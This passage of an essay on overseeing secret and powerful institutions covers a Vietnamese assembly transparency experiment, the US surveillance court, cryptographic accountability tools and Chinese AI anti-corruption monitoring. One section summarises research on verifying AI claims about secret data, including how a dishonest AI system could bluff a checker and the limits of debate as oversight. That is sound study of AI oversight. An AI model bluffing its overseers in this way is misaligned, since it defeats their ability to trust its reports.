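James Anderson, a World Bank economist, reanalysed the data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Sunshine works* (Anderson, 2013) argues that the results, if read correctly, predict that transparency has a net positive effect.

Part of the dispute is about how to read the model, in which the effect of a profile depends on internet use. The negative number in front of subscriptions means that this effect falls as internet use rises, not that it is negative everywhere. In the equations above, a profile reduces questions and criticism only above about 1.5 subscriptions per 100 residents, and the average delegate's province had about 1.3. Anderson finds that the model predicts a positive but not statistically significant effect for the conditions in which more than 80% of delegates worked.

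Anderson also objects to treating internet use only as a measure of how many people could see a profile. Internet access is itself a form of access to information, and delegates from better-connected provinces became more critical. In the fullest model, each extra subscription per 100 residents was associated with a rise of nearly 3 points in the critical share among delegates without profiles. But internet access was not assigned at random, so this could reflect almost any difference between provinces such as Hanoi and Thai Binh. Because profiles were assigned at random in both places, the fall in criticism in the cities is reasonable evidence of what profiles did there, even if internet use isn't the reason.

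The last objection is that the two groups already differed before the experiment. Men made up 64% of the delegates with profiles and 74% of the rest, and the profiled delegates had won their seats in 2007 with slightly smaller vote shares. Malesky and colleagues noticed some imbalances and reported that their conclusions held after adjusting for them. That adjustment is more reassuring for the results on speech, which compare delegates with their own past behaviour, than for those on renomination.

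In a later essay defending his research methods, Malesky (2018, *Researching Vietnamese Politics*) welcomes the reanalysis as the kind of challenge that publishing data makes possible, but he does not debate the statistics.

Anderson is right that the experiment does not show that publicity silenced delegates across Vietnam. But a positive, statistically insignificant estimate is poor evidence that transparency works. The more defensible conclusion is that the profiles brought no measurable improvement on average and reduced questioning and criticism in the few provinces with the most internet users. If audience size explains that reduction, those provinces are a better guide than the typical Vietnamese province of 2010 to a country where nearly everyone is online.

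### When voters have some power

A later experiment in the same assembly gives more direct evidence that elections matter. In *Can Elections Motivate Responsiveness in a Single Party Regime*, Malesky, Todd and Tran (2022) gave some delegates a summary of citizens' views. They also reminded delegates either that the 2021 election would be competitive or that a party decree required them to reflect citizens' preferences.

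Delegates who received citizens' views were 10.5 percentage points more likely to speak on the floor or in closed meetings than those who received firms' views or no information. When delegates also received the election reminder, the increase was 15.2 points. The reminder of the decree had almost no effect. Even limited competition seems to have given delegates a reason to listen, although a poor election result can also damage a delegate's career within the party. The experiment informed delegates about citizens, rather than citizens about delegates.

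Voters in Malaysia have more power than those in Vietnam, and internet access helped turn them against the ruling coalition in 2008. *The unintended consequences of internet diffusion* (Miner, 2015) attributes 6.6 points of the swing to access, nearly half the total, using distance from the main internet network to separate the effect of access from other local differences. The coalition stayed in government but lost its 40-year monopoly on power.

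The closest comparison with the Vietnamese scorecards comes from Uganda, which holds competitive elections but is only partly free. Humphreys and Weinstein gave scorecards to randomly chosen members of parliament there. According to the review by Malesky and colleagues, a pilot analysis found that these members were 50% more likely to participate in later sessions.

Uganda and Vietnam differ in much more than their elections, so comparing them can't show that voters' power to punish politicians explains their different results. The Fed is another reason for caution, since its newcomers became more guarded even in a democracy. Elections affect whose disapproval a politician has most reason to fear, but they don't stop people from playing safe in public.

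*The impact of open government* (Williamson and Eisen, 2016) suggests asking whether the people who receive information can respond to it meaningfully, and whether they can coordinate to change officials' incentives. Vietnamese voters could read the scorecards, but the party still controlled nominations and promotions. The same disclosure would have given the public more power if voters had controlled who was nominated and promoted.

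When a leader controls the careers of everyone else in a cabinet or on a company board, publishing who argued against the leader gives outsiders useful information but also gives the leader a new reason to remove the dissenters. Publishing the leader's own decisions and reasons carries less of that risk. The dissenters' names could go to a court or inspector whom the leader can't dismiss, or stay sealed until the dissenters no longer depend on the leader for their jobs.

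Rulers who silence their critics also lose an early warning of public anger, so they have some reason to tolerate a frank assembly. That reason would be weaker if the ruling party could learn about grievances by using AI to monitor its officials and citizens.

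## The US surveillance court: checking secret decisions without publishing them

Some government decisions stop working once the people they concern find out. A suspect who learns of a wiretap stops using the phone, and a factory that knows the date of a safety inspection tidies up the day before. Publishing the record later, as the Fed does, helps little when an operation runs for decades. For national security surveillance, the United States relies mainly on oversight by a court that meets in secret. The public has to trust that court, although cryptographers have proposed ways for outsiders to check some of its work.

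### When publicity defeats the policy

*Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) describes a conflict within democracy. Citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they know nothing about, but some policies that citizens want would fail if everyone knew about them. Thompson proposes that officials may keep a policy secret only if the public can debate the decision to keep it secret. For example, people can argue about whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing where the cars are.

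This is stricter than Immanuel Kant's test, in which an official asks whether they could announce the principle behind an action without defeating its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on publicity calls Kant's version hypothetical publicity and distinguishes it from actual publicity. An official can apply Kant's test alone and conclude that they have passed, whereas Thompson requires a real debate. Bruno (2017) goes further in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a dissertation Thompson supervised, arguing that secrecy and transparency complement each other.

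The difficulty with Thompson's answer is deciding how much the public needs to know for a meaningful debate. A description vague enough to protect the policy may not tell voters enough to judge it. They might approve of "surveillance of terrorists" without realising that officials take this to include collecting everyone's phone records.

Secret facts are details of a particular case, such as a target's name or an informant's address, whereas secret law consists of rules about what the state may do, or official interpretations of those rules, that the public can't read. Goitein (2016) gives two examples of secret law from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001: the secret legal analyses in which government lawyers approved the CIA's torture of detainees and the warrantless wiretapping of Americans' international communications. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, accepts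 that operational details sometimes need to be secret but argues that the law never should be. Rudesill, in *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government*, finds that all three branches of government produce secret law and that each complains about the others' versions.

*Secret Law* (2018) gives several reasons for keeping law secret, including that publishing a rule can reveal a secret programme or help people get around the rule. The second reason is convincing for a rule like the threshold that triggers a tax audit, because taxpayers who knew the threshold would stay just below it. But the threshold only determines where officials look. A rule that expands what officials may do to people is different, because people cannot challenge it in court or vote against it unless they know it exists.

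### How the surveillance court works

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to authorise and oversee surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), as CNN's *Spy Court Fast Facts* (2026) explains. The chief justice chooses its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts for terms of up to seven years. Usually a single judge hears the government's lawyers, and nobody represents the target. To wiretap someone in the United States, the government must show probable cause to believe the person is working for a foreign power.

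Section 702, which Congress added to the law in 2008, covers surveillance of foreigners abroad. Each year, the court's judges approve the rules for choosing targets and searching the collected messages, but they don't approve each target. Targets often communicate with Americans, so the databases contain many Americans' messages. The FBI can search for those messages and read them without a warrant, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Josh Richman explains in Techdirt.

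From 1979 to 2012 the court approved nearly 34,000 applications and refused 11. Critics concluded that it was a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, replied that government lawyers often revise or withdraw weak applications, and that about a quarter of all applications submitted over three months in 2013 changed substantially under review. Outsiders can't read the applications, so they can't tell from either figure whether the judges decided correctly.

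### What the 2013 disclosures revealed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists many secret documents. The first one they published was an order from the court that required a branch of the phone company Verizon to hand over, every day, records of all its customers' calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

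The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Since 2006 the court had accepted that millions of innocent people's call records were relevant, on the grounds that analysts needed the whole collection to find the few records that mattered. The public could read the statute but not the court's interpretation of it. The Justice Department's published count of 212 applications for business records in 2012 didn't show that a handful of them covered millions of people.

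The call records programme is a hard case for Thompson's test because the public debate that the test requires seemed to take place, but most citizens didn't know what power they were debating. Congress openly debated Section 215 and renewed it in 2011. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who had seen the classified material, warned that year that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules prevented them from saying what they meant.

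Documents the government released after the leak showed that the court had also struggled to learn what the NSA was doing. In 2009 Walton found that the agency had repeatedly searched the phone records in ways the court had prohibited and had described its practices inaccurately. In 2011 another judge, John Bates, found that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He noted that this was the third time in under three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation. The judges learned of these problems because the government eventually reported them. Walton said in 2013 that the court had to rely on the government's information and could not investigate violations on its own.

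The interpretation of Section 215 that allowed the phone records programme lasted seven years while only government lawyers could argue about it, but was rejected within two years once opponents could challenge it. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. Secrecy wasn't the only reason the programme had survived, since some judges upheld it even after the leak.

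### The 2015 reforms and the missing opinion of 2026

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended the bulk collection of call records. Phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request those linked to a specific person, account or device. The act also created a panel of outside lawyers with security clearances. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the court normally appoints one of them to advise it, often by arguing for privacy.

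The third change, aimed directly at secret law, requires the government to review the court's significant opinions for declassification and publish as much as it safely can. This is a form of tiered disclosure, in which judges and some congressional committees see the full record while the public gets the legal reasoning with names and methods blacked out.

The reform depends on the government publishing criticism of itself, and in 2026 the government missed the deadline. According to *Senators* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, the court objected that March to search filters that let analysts extract Americans' messages without the required approvals, written justifications or records. The judges still approved another year of surveillance. The government had 180 days, until 13 September, to release the opinion. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to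 Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported nearly two weeks later that the director of national intelligence still appeared to be withholding it. In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the administration is breaking the law to hide its own misconduct.

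Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. Its supporters consider it vital for preventing terrorist attacks and catching foreign spies (Tucker, 2026, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*), but Congress could not agree to renew it. The House failed to pass even a short extension (Roll Call, 2026, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*). The surveillance continued because the court's March approval was still in force. EPIC, a privacy organisation that is suing for the opinion, describes the court's order as the only legal document allowing the programme to continue. So as Congress tries to bring the law back, the public can't read the court's most recent criticism of how the government used it. Publishing the opinion after the vote would tell voters what went wrong too late for them to influence the decision.

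### Overseers whom a president can dismiss

The surveillance court's judges are federal judges with life tenure, so a president who dislikes a ruling can't dismiss them. Many other people who oversee secret agencies have much weaker protection.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate the inspectors, because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. A notice requirement gives Congress time to object, but the president can still remove an inspector if Congress does nothing.

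The same month, Trump also dismissed the three Democratic members of the privacy board that had criticised the phone records programme. This left one member, too few to conduct official business. Two of the dismissed members sued, and the case went to Walton, the surveillance court's former presiding judge. In May 2025 he ruled that the removals were unlawful. Congress had not explicitly limited the president's power to dismiss members, but Walton reasoned that the board could not provide independent oversight if the president could dismiss anyone who criticised him. An appeals court then suspended his ruling. Even an explicit limit might not have protected the members. Also in May 2025, the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of two other agencies out of office during their lawsuits, even though Congress had barred him from dismissing them without good cause.

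There is a serious case for letting presidents dismiss such officials. Voters elect the president to run the executive branch, and an inspector whom nobody can remove is a powerful official with little accountability. Fixed terms and removal for misconduct would address much of this concern, as long as someone other than the president decides whether misconduct occurred.

Job security alone is not enough, though. The surveillance court's judges could not be fired, but they depended on the NSA to tell them about violations and on the director of national intelligence to publish their opinions. An overseer of secret work also needs a way to obtain information the agency would rather withhold, and a way to warn the public even if the agency objects.

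### Proving something about a secret

Cryptography can partly replace trust in overseers, because it lets outsiders check a specific claim without seeing the information behind it. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describe the problem as a choice between revealing too much and proving nothing. For example, someone who shows an identity card to prove they are an adult also reveals their name and exact date of birth.

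The simplest tool is a commitment. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares it to a lockbox. An official puts a document inside and displays the box in public. Nobody else can read the document (a property cryptographers call hiding), and the official can't swap it for another (binding). When the official later opens the box, everyone can be sure the document was there from the start.

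In practice the box is a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. A common method adds a long random number to the document and runs both through a function that produces the fingerprint. Changing one letter changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same one. The random number prevents people from guessing what the document says. Without it, someone who suspected that a court order named one of 1,000 email addresses could calculate the fingerprint for each and see which one matched.

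A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the hidden data. Bamberger and colleagues explain one version with a colouring puzzle. Suppose an agency claims that it can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, but wants to keep its solution secret. It swaps the three colours around at random, puts each region's colour in a locked box, and lets a checker choose one border. The agency opens the boxes on either side, and the checker confirms that the colours differ. They then repeat this with a new random swap.

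If the agency is bluffing, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, a checker has a 99% chance of missing a single bad border in one round, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing it in 1,000 rounds. The checker learns nothing about the solution, because each round shows only two different colours chosen at random. The puzzle matters because mathematicians can turn any claim into a colouring problem like this one, as long as a computer can quickly check the evidence for the claim. Newer methods replace the many rounds with one short message that anyone can check.

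Secure multiparty computation lets several people calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to one another. Suppose three courts want to publish the total number of surveillance orders they have issued, but none wants to reveal its own count. Each court splits its count into three random-looking numbers, called shares, and sends one to each of three separate offices. All the arithmetic is modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits.

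| | Orders | Share for office 1 | Share for office 2 | Share for office 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 12 | 55 | 80 | 77 |
| Court B | 7 | 31 | 9 | 67 |
| Court C | 21 | 90 | 14 | 17 |
| Total, modulo 100 | 40 | 76 | 3 | 61 |

Court A's shares add up to 212, which becomes 12. Each office adds the shares it received and publishes the result. The three results, 76, 3 and 61, add up to 140, which becomes 40, the correct total. Even if two offices compare their shares from Court A, they learn nothing about its count. If they have 55 and 80, a third share of 77 would make the count 12, a share of 78 would make it 13, and every other possible count fits what they know equally well.

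The total can still reveal a single court's count. If Courts A and B share their counts with each other, they can subtract 12 and 7 from 40 to find that Court C issued 21 orders. With hundreds of courts, all the others would have to combine their counts to find one court's number. A UN (2023) handbook on these techniques therefore treats protecting the data that people put in and limiting what the result reveals as separate goals. It adds that no known technique completely solves the privacy problem.

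### From secret law to sealed court orders

Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, apply these tools to the hardest case, in which both the records and the rules are secret. In their proposal, officials post commitments on a public record that nobody can backdate. An agency can then prove that its hidden records comply with a hidden rule. Citizens can't read the rule, but they can check that the agency followed the version officials had committed to, and that nobody rewrote it afterwards to excuse the agency's actions.

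A year later, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, built and tested a system for ordinary criminal investigations. US police can get court orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal the court orders and forbid the company to tell the user. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forget to unseal the orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He also said that hardly anyone appeals, because the targets don't know about the orders and companies find it cheaper to cooperate.

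Under the system, a judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it on a public record, along with the date when the seal expires. The police then post a commitment to the request they send the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the judge's order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Once the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment. If linking a request to a particular order would reveal too much, the police can prove that it matches one of a large group of orders without saying which.

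Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 and accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under their system, a forged order would have had no matching commitment from a judge. The prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, so an honest company would have had grounds to refuse the request.

The researchers also adapted the method to the structure of the federal courts. Each judge splits a count into 12 shares and sends one to each of the 12 regional appeals courts, which use the shares to calculate the total. The judges' counts stay private as long as at least one appeals court remains honest and secure.

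| Task | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that a request matches one named order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking that it matches one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |
| Adding up counts from 300 judges who share the work equally | Nearly eight minutes |
| Adding up counts from 1,000 judges through 12 appeals courts | Under 20 seconds |

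Harder questions, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders for Google data, took tens of minutes for large groups. All times come from a single computer that simulated the courts with random numbers, and the 20-second figure excludes the time judges need to send their shares, so a real system would be slower. But courts publish such statistics once or twice a year, and the paperwork for an order can already take days, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Smith called the system a "proof of concept" in an announcement by MIT CSAIL (2018), the computer science laboratory where the researchers worked, and hoped that court administrators would adopt the approach.

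Cryptography can also limit how much investigators see. To catch a group of bank robbers, the FBI once obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near any of three banks at the times of the robberies, and found one that had been at all three. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) shows how several agencies could run the same search on encrypted records and unlock only the numbers that appear in every set. Their search of 150,000 records took 10.5 minutes. Any one agency can stop the search by deleting its key if the result includes too many people. That protects the public only if the agencies are independent of one another, since a president who can dismiss all their leaders may be able to obtain every key. Segal and colleagues also insist that the rules for any search involving innocent people's data must be public, even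 when the details of the investigation are secret.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can show that records are consistent with one another, but not that they are complete or true. If Court C enters 1 instead of 21, the published total will be 20, and every step of the calculation will still be correct. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make people record what really happened. In their system, the police and the company can each report the other for false entries, but if they collude, they can post nothing. The last safeguard is a trial, where a judge can ask for the matching entries before admitting the data as evidence. That safeguard is weakest for national security surveillance, because much of the data never reaches a trial.

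A proof also can't show that a rule is just, or even lawful. Suppose the NSA had used Goldwasser and Park's system before 2013. The system might have exposed the agency's violations of the court's limits on searching the phone records, if the agency had logged its searches honestly. But it could also have given the public a valid proof that collecting everyone's records complied with the court's secret interpretation of Section 215, which an appeals court later rejected. The method is much more useful when the rule is public and only the facts are secret.

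The rule must also be precise enough for a computer to apply. A computer can easily check whether the email address in a request matches the one in an order, but the question that mattered in 2013, whether millions of phone records were "relevant" to an investigation, required a legal judgement.

Most of these methods are also secure only if certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, which nobody has proved. A commitment can hide a document even from an opponent with unlimited computing power, but such an opponent could then open the commitment to a different document. No commitment of this kind can give unconditional protection against both dangers. Anyone who keeps the random numbers used to set up Frankle and colleagues' proof system could also forge proofs of false statements. The researchers suggest that several institutions from different branches of government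 generate these numbers together, so that forgery would require all of them to be dishonest.

Finally, someone has to act when a proof fails or never appears. Frankle and colleagues leave punishment to the legal system, so their method gives a court or legislature better information but can't replace either.

### When an AI judges the secret file

An agency could have an AI model read a classified file and judge whether the surveillance was justified, but proving what the model answered would not show that the answer was right. Researchers have already developed zero-knowledge proofs that a particular neural network, such as a large language model, produced a particular output. Such a proof could show that the agency ran the agreed model on the committed file and that the answer was "lawful", without revealing the file.

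Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study claims whose correctness depends on something outside the calculation, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. They call this source an oracle. Both the AI system that makes the claim and the person who checks it can ask the oracle questions. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no method can verify every claim of this kind while keeping the underlying data secret, even if the checker has more time than the original calculation took.

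The proof uses an enormous table of random zeros and ones. The AI system must convince a checker that it knows a row containing only zeros, without identifying the row. A dishonest system could pick any row and behave exactly as if it were all zeros. The checker can catch this only by looking up the row in the real table, but looking up an honest system's row reveals the secret. Similarly, a business partner can't independently test a secret drug molecule without a sample, and a sample reveals the molecule's structure.

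The result also covers debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. A dishonest system can reveal the secret if both systems see it, and the same impossibility applies if only the honest one sees it. The theorem applies only to methods that must work for every possible claim, so it doesn't rule out private checks of particular claims with a more helpful structure.

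Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the problem, which is for the oracle to digitally sign each answer. The AI system can then prove in zero knowledge that genuine signed answers support its conclusion, and the proof relies only on a standard assumption about fingerprint functions. For surveillance, a judge could read the file, answer the legal questions and sign the answers. The public could then check that the agency's conclusion followed from the judge's answers, without seeing the file. An auditor of an AI company's confidential records could do the same.

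The signer still sees the secret, and everyone else has to trust the signer to answer honestly and keep the signing key safe. If the agency controlled the key, or if a president could replace the judge with someone more compliant, the proofs would still be mathematically valid whether or not the signer's answers were true.

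## China: AI systems that monitor officials

An overseer who could search officials' records directly would not have to wait for them to confess, as the US surveillance court had to wait for the NSA. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities have been building software that gives Communist Party investigators this kind of access by searching bank, property and contract records for signs of corruption. Its defenders call it a check on power, but the officials' superiors receive the results and decide what to do with them.

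### Zero Trust

Most of what outsiders know about the Zero Trust system comes from one article in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen, 2019) reported that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had built the system with the Communist Party's internal control bodies, and that it could cross-reference more than 150 protected central and local government databases.

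The system mapped each official's social relationships and looked for events such as a jump in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of the official, a relative or a friend. It could also check satellite images to see whether a village road existed after the government had paid for it. Disciplinary officials trained it by labelling suspicious entries by hand, drawing on their past cases. For each new event, it estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities if that chance passed a threshold.

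Only 30 counties and cities used Zero Trust, about 1% of the country's administrative area. They were mostly poor and remote, and one researcher said this was to avoid large-scale resistance from powerful bureaucrats. The system had reportedly helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012 for offences including embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

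By 2019 several local governments had switched the system off, including three in Hunan province. There is little evidence about their motives, though the newspaper's headline suggests that the system worked too well. One researcher said that they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology", and the governments did not respond to the newspaper. Some officials also objected that no law or regulation authorised a machine to search sensitive databases. This objection was reasonable, though it would also be convenient for a corrupt official.

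Zero Trust could name a suspect quickly, but it was also poor at explaining how it had reached its conclusion. An investigator given only a name has to start from scratch, and the accused official has nothing specific to rebut. Without an explanation, a clerical error can look the same as a well-hidden bribe. Zhang Yi, a disciplinary official in Hunan whose agency still used the system, said that staff checked its results and humans always made the final decision.

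Zhang is the only user the article names. The researchers who described the system's abilities and the reasons for its removal were anonymous, and the article doesn't report how many honest officials the system flagged. Later accounts add little. Futurism's *Did it work too well?* relies on the same newspaper report. *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, Xiong's essay defending China's approach, describes the few local governments as "several provinces".

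### Tender monitoring in Zhejiang

Newer systems are better documented, although mostly by state and party media. Zhejiang province began monitoring local officials' use of power in 2021. *Using AI to Catch Corrupt Officials* (Ma, 2026) reports that the province's system now connects 153 government databases and runs more than 2,900 models. Investigators studied over 1,000 corruption cases and turned the methods they found into more than 300 rules.

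Most detection still compares records against rules that people wrote, while large language models help with tasks such as drafting documents. This makes the warnings easier to explain than Zero Trust's. *A National Exam on Clean Government* (Zhao and Song, 2026) describes one such rule in a district of Hangzhou, where a warning appears when the rent on a collectively owned property falls 30% below its average for the previous three years. An investigator can check whether the rent fell that far, and an official can explain why it did.

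Public tenders are a major target. The best-known case involves Feng Jiang, who managed financing and construction at a state asset centre in the city of Jiangshan. Twenty-six companies had bid to install lighting there, and the software flagged the winner's unusually high score. Investigators found that the tender's technical requirements matched one supplier's equipment. They detained Feng in January 2025, and Reuters reports that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes to pay off review committee members for bidders. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison that November. The account comes from a state television series about corrupt officials, so the authorities chose to publicise this success.

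In February 2026 eight national agencies issued guidelines for using AI in tendering. *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding* (Zhu 2026) describes 20 uses, from checking tender documents to detecting collusion between bidders. Selected provinces and cities were to start with the most important uses in 2026, and the rest of the country is to follow by the end of 2027. A government spokesperson described a move to "AI-led review with human assistance", which would bring China closer to Albania, where the government has appointed an AI minister for public tenders.

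Zhejiang describes the division of labour the other way round, with AI assisting and experts deciding, because Chinese law gives the decision to a human committee. Its water authority uses a language model to check bids and give the experts a reference opinion, but not a score. Ji (2026), in *How AI Bid Evaluation Can Respect Discretion*, reports that in one pilot the experts' assessments differed from the AI's by only 5.1% on average, more than 75% less than before. Officials treat this as greater consistency. But they also review large differences afterwards and can enter them in the supervision and credit records, so an expert who disagrees with the AI takes a risk. Some of the agreement may come from experts playing safe, as newcomers did at the Fed. An engineer told Ji that the AI may undervalue innovative designs because they fall outside its historical data, which is when an expert's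 dissent would be most useful. Bidders may also learn to tailor their bids to the AI.

At least four provinces and cities are using AI to re-examine old projects, according to Phoenix's *AI Catches Corrupt Officials* (2026). Caution has spread beyond the review committees. Wang Conghu, a procurement professor, told the news site that some bodies issuing tenders now hesitate even to hold normal meetings with companies.

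### How many warnings are right?

Even an accurate system wrongly flags many people when most of those it monitors are honest. Suppose it monitors 1,000,000 officials, of whom 2% are corrupt, and it flags 90% of the corrupt officials and 5% of the others. It would flag 18,000 corrupt officials and 49,000 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
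| Not corrupt | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flagged officials are corrupt, or about 27%. If investigators were as accurate as the system and judged each case independently, they would confirm 16,200 of the corrupt officials and wrongly accuse 2,450 honest ones, so 87% of their accusations would be right. If they relied on the system's judgment instead, they would repeat its mistakes.

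Zhejiang's system had issued 198,000 serious warnings by August 2025, and a reported 73% were verified, compared with 27% in the example. To match that rate, the system in the example could wrongly flag only about 0.7% of honest officials. But a warning concerns a transaction rather than a person, and a verified warning may reveal only an irregular payment. Investigators forwarded 59,000 leads, far fewer than the roughly 145,000 verified warnings that the 73% rate implies. In the Zhejiang city of Tongxiang, which monitors 392 state-owned companies, Zhao and Song report that the software issued 388 warnings and blocked another 3,447 transactions. These systems produced 141 leads, and the authorities punished 18 people. None of these figures measure how many corrupt officials the software missed.

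False alarms are especially dangerous when a leader can choose which flags to pursue. If 1,000 officials in the example had opposed the leader and were as honest as everyone else, the system would flag 67 of them, including 49 who had done nothing wrong. The leader could order investigations of all 67 and ignore the flags against allies, and every investigation would be based on a warning the system had actually issued. A more accurate system would avoid flagging most of the 49, but the leader could still protect corrupt allies.

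### Does it restrain the powerful?

Xiong argues that China's anti-corruption AI constrains people with power instead of controlling citizens. *2026: AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Chinese commentator's collection of reported cases, many of which support this. In Shandong province, a village finance administrator had mixed compensation for villagers' land with his own business funds, and investigators compared the payment records and closed the case in 40 days. In Sichuan, software flagged a nursing home that was spending 20% more per very poor resident than the county average. Its deputy director had invented care subsidies. Officials like these may be minor figures in the party, but they have a lot of power over a villager or a nursing home resident.

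If theft can be found in the records, its victims also don't have to risk complaining. Fortune (2025) describes a farming family in Jiangsu province who have repeatedly tried to reach Beijing to ask the government to stop local officials from seizing their land. The authorities receive details of the family's train tickets, purchases and phone calls, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house. Masked men have stopped them from travelling, and two family members face trial. This supports the case for monitoring officials, but it also undermines Xiong's contrast, because surveillance of citizens is protecting local officials from a complaint.

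The monitoring also reaches officials above village level. Phoenix lists a former department head at the national securities regulator among the officials caught with the help of technology. Investigators accuse the former department head of taking 2,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether. But the party's leaders control the investigators. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which directs anti-corruption work, is a party body that shares its organisation with a state commission. Its head sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest leadership group. Xinhua's *Communiqué of the Sixth Plenary Session* (2026), which sets out the commission's priorities, tells inspectors to uphold Xi Jinping's leadership and strengthen "political supervision" as well as fight corruption.

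A system in the city of Chongqing shows how broad political supervision can be. It scores the "political ecology" of 255 party committees below the city's leadership, using data from 27 bodies on matters such as appointments, inspections and discipline. The criteria include political leadership and ideological guidance, and the city's party committee oversees the whole process, according to the party discipline newspaper's *Technology Empowers Political Supervision* (2026). The system has issued 323 warning notices, including one about the risk of losing state assets at a city-owned company. Leaders could also use the scores to identify politically unreliable subordinates.

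Kam (2025), in *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, warns that aligning such AI with the party's political norms could centralise power. Cowhig likewise thinks automated auditing can favour centralisation, depending on who controls the data and decides what counts as abnormal. Local leaders could switch off Zero Trust, which made it a weak check on them. A system they can't switch off would restrain them better, but it would also make them more dependent on whoever runs it. An official whom a superior warns instead of punishing may owe that superior a good deal of loyalty.

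The investigators face some scrutiny. In the first half of 2026, disciplinary bodies opened cases against 1,685 of their own staff, punished 1,535 and sent 138 to prosecutors, according to the disciplinary commission (2026). But the investigators' own hierarchy handled these cases, and it could not investigate its leaders without their consent.

The commission plans to expand the technology. In January 2026 it called for faster construction of a "digital disciplinary inspection and supervision system", though in June it said it would develop language models prudently. China Economic Net's *Digital Technology and the Supervision of Power* (2026), a commentary from a university's school of discipline inspection, warns of biased algorithms, invented outputs and deliberately corrupted data. It recommends tighter security and access controls, which would leave the party in charge of both the system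 and its safeguards.

### Relatives who hold no office

Corrupt officials often hide money and contracts behind relatives, so an investigator who ignored families would miss many cases. *Technology Helps Find Problems Precisely* (2026), an article in the discipline newspaper, describes a case from Hubei province. Inspectors found that a village had leased land too cheaply to someone who also kept a subsidy meant for the village, and that this person was related to village officials.

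Mapping every official's relatives and friends in advance is harder to justify, because these people have not taken public office and most have done nothing suspicious. Yang (2026), in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, quotes one scholar who wants platforms that analyse kinship ties across departments, and another who wants clear limits on data use and strict compliance with China's privacy law. Investigators could satisfy much of what both scholars want by starting with the contract. An unusually low rent would justify checking whether the tenant was related to the officials who approved the lease, but not reading the bank records of every official's cousins.

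### If the results went to independent courts

Feng's case reached a court, but only after the party's investigators had chosen to pursue him. China's courts are also under party leadership. A judge whom the party couldn't dismiss could require investigators to explain a warning, disclose the system's error rate and let the accused official challenge the data. The judge could also demand specific grounds before anyone searched a relative's accounts. A system like Zero Trust would then need a law authorising its searches, and investigators would need enough evidence to prove their case without its score.

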